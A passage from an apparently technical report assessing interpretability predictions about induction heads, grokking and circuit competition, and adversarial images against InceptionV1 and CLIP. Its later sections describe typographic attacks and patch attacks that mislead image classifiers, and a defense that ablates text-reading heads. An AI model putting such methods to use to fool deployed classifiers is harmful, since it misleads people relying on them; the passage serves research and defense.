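The 2022 score measures how much the loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token, while few-shot accuracy measures how often a model completes a new case correctly after a few worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. Copying alone can produce a large fall in loss. Suppose copying can supply the next token 10% of the time at position 50 and 40% of the time at position 500, and lowers the loss by 1.3 nats whenever it can. Copying then lowers the average loss by 0.13 nats at position 50 and 0.52 nats at position 500. The difference of 0.39 nats is close to the 0.4 nats at which the 2022 score settled after the phase change.

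There is good evidence that induction circuits lower the loss. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), researchers transplanted the induction circuit from a language model with some training on text into a model with otherwise random weights. After 30 million words of further training, the transplant gave about 80% of the benefit of starting with the whole trained model. However, the benefit of starting with the whole trained model shrank from a 45% reduction in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) after 10 million words to only 1% after 300 million.

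Few-shot accuracy seems to depend more on function vector heads than on induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and then inserted that average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled. If the correct answer became more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the task.

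The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of heads, and vice versa, so removing the strongest induction heads can also remove heads that encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test but kept the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

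The ranking reversed when the measure was how much the loss falls with context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads then mattered more than function vector heads, though the gap narrowed in larger models. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had no clearly larger effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the strong ablation results of 2022, which came from small models without MLPs.

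The few-shot comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because the researchers selected those heads for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads only for where they attend in random text. The researchers used different tasks for selection and testing, which removes part of the advantage. The bias also can't explain why induction heads did no better than random ones in the larger models. That result is the strongest evidence against the broad version of the 2022 claim.

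Induction heads could still be a necessary step toward few-shot learning. In Pythia models, they appeared around training step 1,000, while function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise around when induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads, and suggested removing induction heads during training to test this.

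### Training with more copying, and with less

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training a model on text that strengthens these heads should improve its few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*) mixed short snippets into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each snippet was a run of 20 random tokens, repeated once. They used the most snippets at the start of training, gradually reduced them to none, and gave every model of a given size the same amount of computation.

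Training with the snippets made induction heads more active but hardly changed few-shot performance. At 0.5 billion parameters, the average score over 14 standard benchmarks was 23.9 with the snippets and 23.6 without. At 1 billion, the best snippet variant scored 24.3 and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2, but the natural-text model did best on a separate set of simple few-shot tasks. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt all the models more than removing random heads did, and it hurt the natural-text models most. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets produced extra copying activity that the models didn't depend on.

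The researchers also tried to train backward copying, using snippets whose second half repeated the first half in reverse. Heads for backward copying barely appeared at any size. So repetition in the data doesn't always produce a matching circuit, even when researchers design the data to produce one.

The opposite intervention is more informative because it tests whether few-shot learning can develop without much copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one, which they call Hapax, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a repeated pair, about 32% of all tokens. Hapax still received the repeated text as input but was not directly trained to predict those tokens.

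The training suppressed copying as intended. By step 5,000, Hapax correctly continued repeated random sequences only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random scored 93.5%, so a general loss of training signal did not cause the drop. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point put more than 80% of their attention on the token an induction head should attend to. Only one head in Hapax did so, and it developed gradually.

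The researchers then tested both models with five examples per prompt on 34 "abstractive" tasks, which ask for something other than a copy of the input. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples. They therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the question. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

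| Task type (number of tasks) | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer kept out of examples | Hapax, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

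Hapax performed almost as well as the ordinary model overall, and better when copying an answer from the prompt couldn't help. Under that condition, the ordinary model's score on the sentence-level tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its apparent skill on them came from repeating answers in the prompt. Both models began to learn the abstractive tasks at about the same point in training. Function vector heads still formed in Hapax and still mattered for its answers.

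The 2022 score would have supported the opposite conclusion, because it improved suddenly in the ordinary model and appeared to get worse in Hapax during training. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only on tokens that the models couldn't predict by copying, the sudden improvement in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models showed no statistically significant difference. The sudden improvement seen in 2022 therefore seems to have come mostly from models learning to copy.

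The prediction that the abrupt formation of induction heads opens the way to in-context learning in general had been on record since 2022, so this was a fair test of it, and it failed for abstractive tasks. The result held at 2.8 billion parameters, and two further seeds showed similar trends. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for induction heads, since Hapax kept some of the attention pattern. A stricter version, which also ignored the loss on near-repeats such as the same word with and without a leading space, copied even less. Of the 24 tasks where it differed significantly from the ordinary model, it did worse on 17. With the answers kept out of the examples, it did better on 16 of 26. But this version ignored the loss on more than half of all tokens, so its worse results may come from missing other useful training signal as well as from weaker copying.

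## Grokking experiments that tested predictions about competing circuits

The jump in in-context learning comes while a language model is still improving on its training text, whereas the jump in grokking comes long after a network has fit its training data perfectly. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported grokking in 2021. Their small networks first memorized the training examples and did badly on everything else, then suddenly began to generalize after about ten times as much training. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues attributed the delay to competition between two circuits and used that explanation to predict two behaviors they had not seen reported.

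### The circuit for modular addition

Most research on grokking uses modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the questions. It quickly got every training question right, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents numbers as angles, combines the angles of $a$ and $b$ using trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit of roughly:

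$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

The sum runs over five "key frequencies" ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with a weight $\alpha_k$. For 100 + 50, the correct answer, 37, makes $a+b-c$ equal to 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If the weights are all 1, 37 scores 5 and its neighbor 38 scores about −2. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while keeping only these five lowered it by 70%.

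Nanda and colleagues used these ablations to define two measures that they could apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss, computed with only the key frequencies, falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. Excluded loss, computed on the training data with the key frequencies removed, rises as the network relies less on memorized answers. Both began to move in the expected direction after about 1,400 epochs. Test loss stayed flat until about 9,400 epochs and then dropped suddenly, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the rest of the memorized solution.

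Neither measure predicted the jump. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and apply them retroactively. Calculating these two required the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified only after training. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the transition would happen.

### Why the amount of data should matter

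Varma and colleagues started from the effect of weight decay on the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2$$

Here $P$ is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. A network that gets every training example right can still reduce its prediction loss by making its logits larger, which makes its answers more confident. But larger logits usually require larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. When two circuits fit the training data, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

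In this account, grokking has three ingredients. The network can fit the data with either a generalizing circuit or a memorizing one, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and it takes longer to learn. The researchers simulated this with two lookup tables whose strengths could change during training. With all three ingredients, test loss fell after a delay. It never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient, and there was no delay when both tables learned at the same speed. The simulation shows that the ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks have them, because the researchers built them in.

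The new predictions were based on how efficiency changes with the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store each additional example, so it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits. A generalizing circuit already gets the new example right, so the norm it needs stays the same. Suppose the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce logits of a certain size, while the memorizing circuit needs 20 for 500 examples and 40 for 2,000. The two are equally efficient at some dataset size between 500 and 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

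If a network has grokked and researchers continue training it on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing those examples takes smaller weights than generalizing. The network should then lose its ability to generalize, which the paper calls ungrokking. Weight decay penalizes both circuits, so its strength should affect how fast the network changes but not which circuit needs smaller weights. The critical size should therefore be the same at any strength of weight decay.

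Near the critical size, the theory allows either a mixture of two circuits or a single circuit. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's norm by $s$ multiplies its logits by $s^\kappa$. Producing a logit of size $w$ then requires a squared norm proportional to $w^{2/\kappa}$. If $\kappa = 1$, one circuit producing a logit of 10 requires 100 units of squared norm, but two equally efficient circuits producing 5 each require 50 in total, so training should favor a mixture. If $\kappa = 4$, one circuit requires about 3.2 units and two require about 4.5, so training should favor a single circuit. The predicted outcome changes at $\kappa = 2$. A mixture would give semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy, because the two circuits agree on the training examples but not on new ones.

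### The four tests

Varma and colleagues used one-layer transformers and a modulus of 113 for their main tests. They first tested the claim about efficiency by training networks on random labels to isolate memorization and on large datasets to isolate generalization. For the generalizing networks, they checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric pattern. As predicted, when the dataset grew, memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, and generalizing networks did not. However, results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

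The assumed power law between norm and logits did much worse. In the comments on a forum post also titled *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, one of the researchers wrote that almost all their evidence seemed to contradict the power law, and that their quantitative predictions "fell pretty flat". The theory therefore succeeded mostly in predicting the direction of an effect or the shape of a curve.

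The second and third tests concerned ungrokking. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 questions, then continued training on small subsets, including seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 questions with ten seeds each. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Nine other tasks also showed ungrokking, and the transition point was independent of weight decay for most but not all of them.

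Some loss of accuracy would not have been surprising, because the networks had originally trained on the questions later used as the test set, and neural networks often forget what they learned earlier when they train on something else (catastrophic forgetting). But catastrophic forgetting gives little reason to expect a sharp threshold that stays the same when weight decay changes. Someone who knew only that weaker weight decay slows grokking might well have guessed that it would also reduce the final amount of forgetting.

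The fourth test, for semi-grokking, gave the weakest result. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and the researchers guessed that many of the semi-grokked networks would have done the same with more training. Failing to find semi-grokking would not have counted against the theory, which also allowed that outcome.

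The critical dataset size was less well defined than in the theory. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalized fell to about 70% only with 800 to 1,000. The starting point shouldn't matter if relative efficiency alone determines the final state. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because initialization and training also affect which circuits a network learns.

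*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* describes its results as confirmed advance predictions. By the stricter standard used here, they are guided tests, because the predictions and results appeared together. Ungrokking is still unusually good evidence, because the theory implied a behavior that the researchers had not seen reported, and some rival theories implied the opposite. The paper argues that if grokking were only a matter of finding the right representation, a network that had already found it shouldn't ungrok. If networks instead wandered randomly among solutions, they might ungrok without any change in the data, but this didn't happen even in runs much longer than the time to grok. The theory predicted the shape of the transition, but Varma confirmed on the podcast AXRP (2024) that it can't predict the dataset size at which ungrokking will occur.

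### How much came from reverse engineering

The theory's account of generalization is based on a circuit that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered for modular addition. Researchers disagree about which algorithm networks learn for the related task of multiplying elements of a group. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the modular addition circuit strengthens after the network has memorized its training data. Varma and colleagues used the circuit's trigonometric pattern to identify generalizing networks and to estimate the circuit's strength during training, which they found very useful in forming their theory.

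The theory's account of the memorizing circuit is mostly an assumption. Varma and colleagues say they don't understand how the networks memorize. In networks with both circuits, they attributed to memorization whatever part of the logits the trigonometric pattern didn't account for, and they warn that this probably underestimates memorization. Their theory also treats the circuits as independent until their logits are added at the output. On the podcast AXRP, Varma called this "completely unrealistic" and said the two solutions share many weights.

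None of the four predictions depends on the network using sines and cosines. Someone could have derived them without examining the weights, by assuming that a network can either memorize or generalize and that only memorizing requires larger weights as the dataset grows. Reverse engineering made this assumption more credible and helped the researchers measure part of it. The successful tests therefore support the general idea of competition more than any detailed account of the network's parts.

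The theory also does not explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. Varma suggests that the circuit has several components that are useful only together. Singh and colleagues later found something similar for induction heads.

### Is weight decay the cause?

Varma and colleagues identified the main weakness in their explanation as the fact that some networks grok without weight decay. They suggested that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, as weight decay does, and concluded that their explanation was incomplete rather than wrong.

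In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) proposed a different role for weight decay. Once a network has fit its training data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits, which leaves its answers unchanged. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format, once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, the other logits' contributions to the probability formula are lost to rounding. The computed loss is then exactly zero and the example no longer pushes the network toward its correct answer, so training can stall before the network learns to generalize.

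The researchers tested this by replacing the exponential in the probability formula with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had remained at chance on test questions then grokked without weight decay, even as their parameter norm rose substantially. In a second experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, and the networks generalized without the usual delay. These results show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm. They count less against the idea of efficiency, because a rising norm doesn't indicate which circuit produces more logit per unit of norm. Rounding errors also don't explain why the ungrokking threshold should be the same at different strengths of weight decay.

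Other experiments confirm that weight decay has a large effect, but only within a certain range. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) used a modulus of 97, and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) used a modulus of 10 and a network with only 12,000 parameters. The table gives the share of runs that grokked.

| Weight decay | *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* |
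|---|---|---|
| 0 | not tested | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 30% | not tested |
| 5.0 | 0% | not tested |

With a modulus of 97, networks grokked about six times sooner at a weight decay of 1.0 than at 0.1. This fits the theory of Varma and colleagues, and some of the failures at low weight decay may reflect too little training time. The failures at high weight decay are different because strong enough weight decay can prevent a network from learning the task at all. The prediction that weight decay doesn't affect the threshold can therefore hold only at moderate strengths.

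In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm directly. Their networks grokked at nearly the same norm each time in ordinary training, but they didn't have to reach that norm to grok. When the researchers held the norm fixed throughout training, the networks also grokked at other norms, though later at higher ones. Raising the fixed norm by 10% of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the time to grok. This is good evidence that the norm affects timing in these networks. It is also compatible with competing circuits, since a network with a fixed norm could still get larger logits by shifting weight to the more efficient circuit. However, Truong and colleagues didn't manipulate the circuits themselves.

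Mathematical models suggest that grokking may arise in more than one way. In the linear models of *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), only weight decay still moves the relevant weights late in training, and the grokking delay measured in modular addition followed the scaling these models predicted. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyzed a model with one weak but reliable feature and many irrelevant ones. The model quickly fits the training data using the irrelevant features but learns the reliable one slowly, so it groks even without weight decay. Too much weight decay keeps it from reaching good test accuracy.

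Generalization can also disappear without any reduction in the data. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks without weight decay for up to about 10 million steps. Test accuracy rose and later collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Adding weight decay made the collapse smaller in their image classifier. The theory of Varma and colleagues assumes weight decay, so it neither predicts nor rules out this "anti-grokking".

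On AXRP in 2024, Varma agreed that the theory implies that a network that groks without weight decay should ungrok below some critical dataset size, provided that training favors efficient circuits in another way. The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained with the modified probability formula would be good candidates for testing this prediction.

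## Images designed from vision features, and typographic attacks on CLIP

Most of the predictions so far have concerned training, but researchers can also test their understanding of a finished network. If they know what its parts respond to, they should be able to design an image that the network will misclassify in a particular way.

### Patches chosen from a map of features

One early test used InceptionV1, which sorts photos into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photos through the network and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into cells and averaged the activations in each cell. They then generated an image that would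 produce each average (feature visualization), to show roughly what the network was detecting. They also estimated which labels each cell supported by calculating how quickly a label's logit would rise as the activations grew.

Carter and colleagues then compared the cells that support two similar labels. Among those favoring "great white shark" over "grey whale", one cell's picture looked like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. This cell supported the label "baseball" most strongly. If the network uses one detector for both, a baseball should count as evidence for a shark. When they pasted a baseball into a photo of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

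The small baseball is the better evidence, because hardly anyone who hadn't looked inside the network would expect a baseball to make it label a whale as a shark. Anyone might expect the answer "baseball" for a photo with a baseball in it.

Carter and colleagues tested how often such patches work by trying ten for each pair of labels on 1,000 training photos. The patches changed the answer to the intended label in about two out of five photos, or about half when the researchers could pick the best corner and size for each photo. They also compared each patch with a square of random noise, since any patch can hide part of the object. The researchers chose the patches because they looked promising. They warn that some comparisons between labels suggest no patches, that some of the pictured features have no effect, and that they tested only one network.

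In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with logical formulas instead of pictures. For each of 512 neurons near the output of a scene-recognition network, a program searched for the combination of labeled concepts that best matched the parts of photos where the neuron fired. One formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This neuron's firing made the label "swimming hole" more likely, so coloring the water blue should make that label less likely. When the researchers did this, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Another neuron made "clean room" more likely but also fired for ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photo of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

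Mu and Andreas also tried these images on three other scene networks. Blue water had the same effect in many of them, which suggests a bias in the shared training photos. Someone who had studied those photos might have made the same prediction without looking at any neurons. The igloo did not work across networks, so it probably exploited a quirk of the network they had examined and would have been hard to guess from the photos. These examples are hand-picked and come without success rates. The formulas also fit loosely, with an average overlap of about 0.1 between a formula and its neuron's firing, where 1 would be a perfect match.

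### From interpretation to search

Later researchers relied less on interpreting features and more on searching for patches that worked. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) first optimized artificial patches to fool a network, then looked for natural objects that resembled the patches and pasted in photos of those objects. In one case, where the goal was to make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, the paper found no evidence that feature visualization could have suggested anything useful.

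Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the whole process. For each attack, their program makes ten artificial patches and searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activations late in the network. It tests the best 300 and keeps 10. The program found working patches for all nine successful ImageNet attacks that the researchers knew of. They also mention a failure from the 2021 work, in which patches meant to make the network classify traffic lights as flies did not work.

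They then ran 5,000 attacks between labels that the network already tended to confuse. The 50,000 patches showed natural objects that the network did not classify as the target, and 6.9% of them worked on at least half of the photos. Of the patches that the researchers cut from photos of the target object itself, 10.4% worked that often. The method did much worse on unrelated labels. When the goal was to make clothing look like traffic objects, such as fire engines and street signs, only 1 patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photos.

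These rates measure how well a search performs, not how often a prediction comes true. The program tries 300 candidates and keeps the best 10, like the researcher in the earlier example who tried five word swaps and reported the one that worked. The program also apparently chose and scored the patches on the same photos, since ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photos per label.

Interpretability tools have also found comparatively few flaws that nobody had suspected, as Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 flaws in a network, such as a tendency to label photos containing a fork as "cicada", and checked whether the tools could reveal them. Sixteen of the tools highlight the important parts of an image. When given photos that already contained a trigger, such as the fork, most of these struggled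 to beat a simple edge detector.

### How CLIP matches images to captions

The best-known prediction of this kind concerns CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which both produce lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on images and captions from the internet, so that an image's list would point in nearly the same direction as its caption's. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

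$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Here $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ is the list for image $I$ and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ is the list for text $t$. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on those labels. CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a small difference in similarity becomes a large difference in probability. If "apple" scores 0.25 and "iPod" scores 0.29, "iPod" is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable.

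Photos on the internet often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as brand names and the text on street signs. CLIP learned to respond to writing in photos, which helps it match photos to captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described neurons in CLIP's image network that respond to a subject in several forms. One fires for photos of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the written word "spider". The comparable neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photos of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

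Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable and another 18% partly interpretable. They also tested one neuron's description on new images. While labeling images for a neuron that fires for Donald Trump, they noticed that the only four images about black and gay rights strongly inhibited it. To get more examples, they took the top ten search results for each topic without checking the activations first. These images reliably inhibited the neuron too. This is a careful test of what a neuron responds to, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects CLIP's answers.

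### From the finance neuron to the piggy bank

One way to see how neurons affect the answer is to fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to their activations. The logit for label $c$ is then a weighted sum:

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_i w_{c,i}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{c,i}$ is its weight for that label. If a neuron has a large positive weight for "piggy bank", anything that makes it fire will raise the logit for "piggy bank", even if the photo contains no piggy bank.

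OpenAI described such a neuron in its announcement of the research. The "finance neuron" fires for piggy banks and for the written string "\$\$\$". Writing dollar signs over a photo of another object should therefore push CLIP's classification toward "piggy bank". The researchers tried this on a photo of a poodle, and the model labeled it a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues also put false handwritten labels on several common objects. When they put a piece of paper reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. They called the technique a typographic attack.

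They measured how often it works by adding text at the same eight positions to 1,000 ImageNet photos and classifying the results with linear probes. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the top answer to the target. Without added text, the probes labeled 74.2% of the photos correctly. The best attacks succeeded about 97% of the time while changing around 7% of the pixels. The table shows four of the nine attacks.

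| Target label | Added text | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Searching through label names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | \$\$\$ | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

### What the neurons added

Predicting that false writing would mislead CLIP doesn't require any knowledge of its neurons. According to the article's contribution statement, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. Radford proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Someone who knew only that CLIP did this could have guessed that writing "pizza" on a photo of a chihuahua would make "pizza" a likely answer. The researchers found six of their nine attacks, including the pizza attack,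 by searching ImageNet's label names for short ones that worked.

Neurons were more useful for choosing words that are not label names, although "trash" is an obvious choice for "waste container". The dollar signs are a better example, because ImageNet also has labels for cash machines and slot machines, and knowing that CLIP can read is no reason to expect "piggy bank" instead. "Meow" is similar, since ImageNet has several kinds of cat. These two attacks had the lowest success rates in the table, but a 36% success rate is still far above what an arbitrary string would probably achieve with 1,000 possible labels.

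By this report's scoring questions, the dollar-sign attack is a guided test with a specific and unlikely result. The researchers did not compare it with attacks using words someone might have guessed without seeing the neurons, such as "savings" or "oink", so it is unclear how much examining the neurons helped.

Someone who predicts a network's abilities by inspecting its neurons can also miss some. OpenAI noted that CLIP can often recognize photos taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighborhood. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the ability did not seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city".

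### Is "iPod" a wrong answer?

Some readers objected that CLIP had not really made a mistake. The photo contained both an apple and the word "iPod", and the list of labels had no option for an apple with a note on it. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and a caption for that photo might well mention the iPod. CLIP could be representing both the apple and the word correctly and still have to pick one label. People who tried better-worded captions found that the errors were much less common.

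This is a good objection to the claim that CLIP confuses apples with iPods, but it works less well against the attacks derived from neurons. A photo of a poodle covered in dollar signs contains neither a piggy bank nor the words "piggy bank", so CLIP was not choosing between two correct descriptions. The objection also matters little for scoring the prediction, because the prediction was about how CLIP's answer would change, not whether the new answer would be reasonable. Someone who uses CLIP to sort photos into fixed categories will get the wrong category whether or not the answer is a reasonable description.

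Small, targeted changes to an image's pixels can also mislead CLIP. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort put a sticker reading "BIRD" on a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified the picture as a bird. Pixel changes then switched the answer to "frog", although the picture contained neither a frog nor the word. Knowing which neurons respond to text doesn't help predict the switch to "frog".

### Images built from descriptions of neurons

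In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used neurons to choose objects that should mislead CLIP, and checked whether words chosen without neurons worked equally well. The 2021 work lacked this comparison.

Their version of CLIP uses a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An additional "class token" collects information from the patches, and its final state becomes CLIP's representation of the image. Neurons have little direct effect on that representation. Ablating them one at a time also reveals little, because other neurons often compensate. The researchers instead calculated each neuron's "second-order effect", which is its contribution through the attention heads in later layers.

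For any one neuron, this effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images and pointed in roughly the same direction each time. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the researchers could approximate this direction as a weighted sum of the directions for a few words. One neuron's list included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects showed both cars and boats. If the same neuron responds to both, boat-related objects might push CLIP toward a car label.

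To make CLIP mistake a horse for an automobile, the researchers took the difference $v$ between the text representations of the two labels. They selected the 100 neurons whose directions $r_n$ were most closely aligned with $v$ (or with its opposite) and gave each word $j$ a score:

$$s_j=\sum_n \gamma_{j,n}\,(v\cdot r_n)$$

Here $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the description of neuron $n$. A word scores highly if it has a large weight in the descriptions of neurons that push toward "automobile". A language model then wrote scene descriptions that combined a horse with some of the 25 highest-scoring words but left out anything related to automobiles. An image generator turned the descriptions into 100 pictures. The researchers repeated this three times and removed pictures that lacked the horse or contained an automobile.

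They made the same kind of pictures with words from 100 random neurons and with words that CLIP's text network places closest to $v$. The table shows how many pictures out of 100 CLIP misclassified when choosing between the two labels.

| Object in the picture and wrong label | Words from random neurons | Words closest to $v$ | Words from selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, "automobile" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
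| Dog, "deer" | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, "frog" | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, "truck" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, "automobile" | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

On average, words from the selected neurons fooled CLIP with about 10 pictures in 100, compared with 2 for the closest words and fewer than 1 for random neurons. Neuron descriptions based on the effects of removing a neuron did no better than the closest words. Looking at the right internal quantity therefore gave an advantage over a method that used only CLIP's text network. The advantage is uncertain for birds and frogs because results varied a lot across the three repetitions.

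This is better evidence for the value of neurons than the piggy bank example, but the predictions still failed about 90% of the time. Some failures came from the other models involved, since an image generator may leave out the object meant to mislead CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues also note that they treated neurons separately, so their method can't account for a neuron that pushes toward the wrong label but may stay inactive when another one is firing.

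### The attention heads that carry written text

If particular parts of CLIP carry the influence of written words, removing those parts should protect it from typographic attacks without harming its recognition of objects. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

They first trained linear probes to identify either the object or the written word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while the attention layers added information about the word abruptly in the second half of the network. The researchers then placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photos and measured what share of each head's attention to the image went to that area. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

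The highest-scoring head in the smallest model attended more to the image when the researchers added words to ImageNet photos. It also did this for some unaltered photos, and when the researchers looked at those, they found watermarks and copyright tags.

To build the defense, the researchers went through the heads from the highest score down and switched off a head's contribution to the class token if this improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1 percentage point, and switched off at most about 10% of the heads in any model. Since they kept only the changes that helped on images with computer-added text, some improvement on similar images was almost guaranteed. On three harder test sets, made up of photos of real objects with real written labels, accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed within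 1 point of the original, and the largest drop was 1.7 points.

In another experiment, Hufe and colleagues left the heads in place and changed where they attended. Shifting attention from the image to the class token itself weakened the attacks, and shifting it toward the image strengthened them. An effect in both directions is hard to explain as general damage from removing parts.

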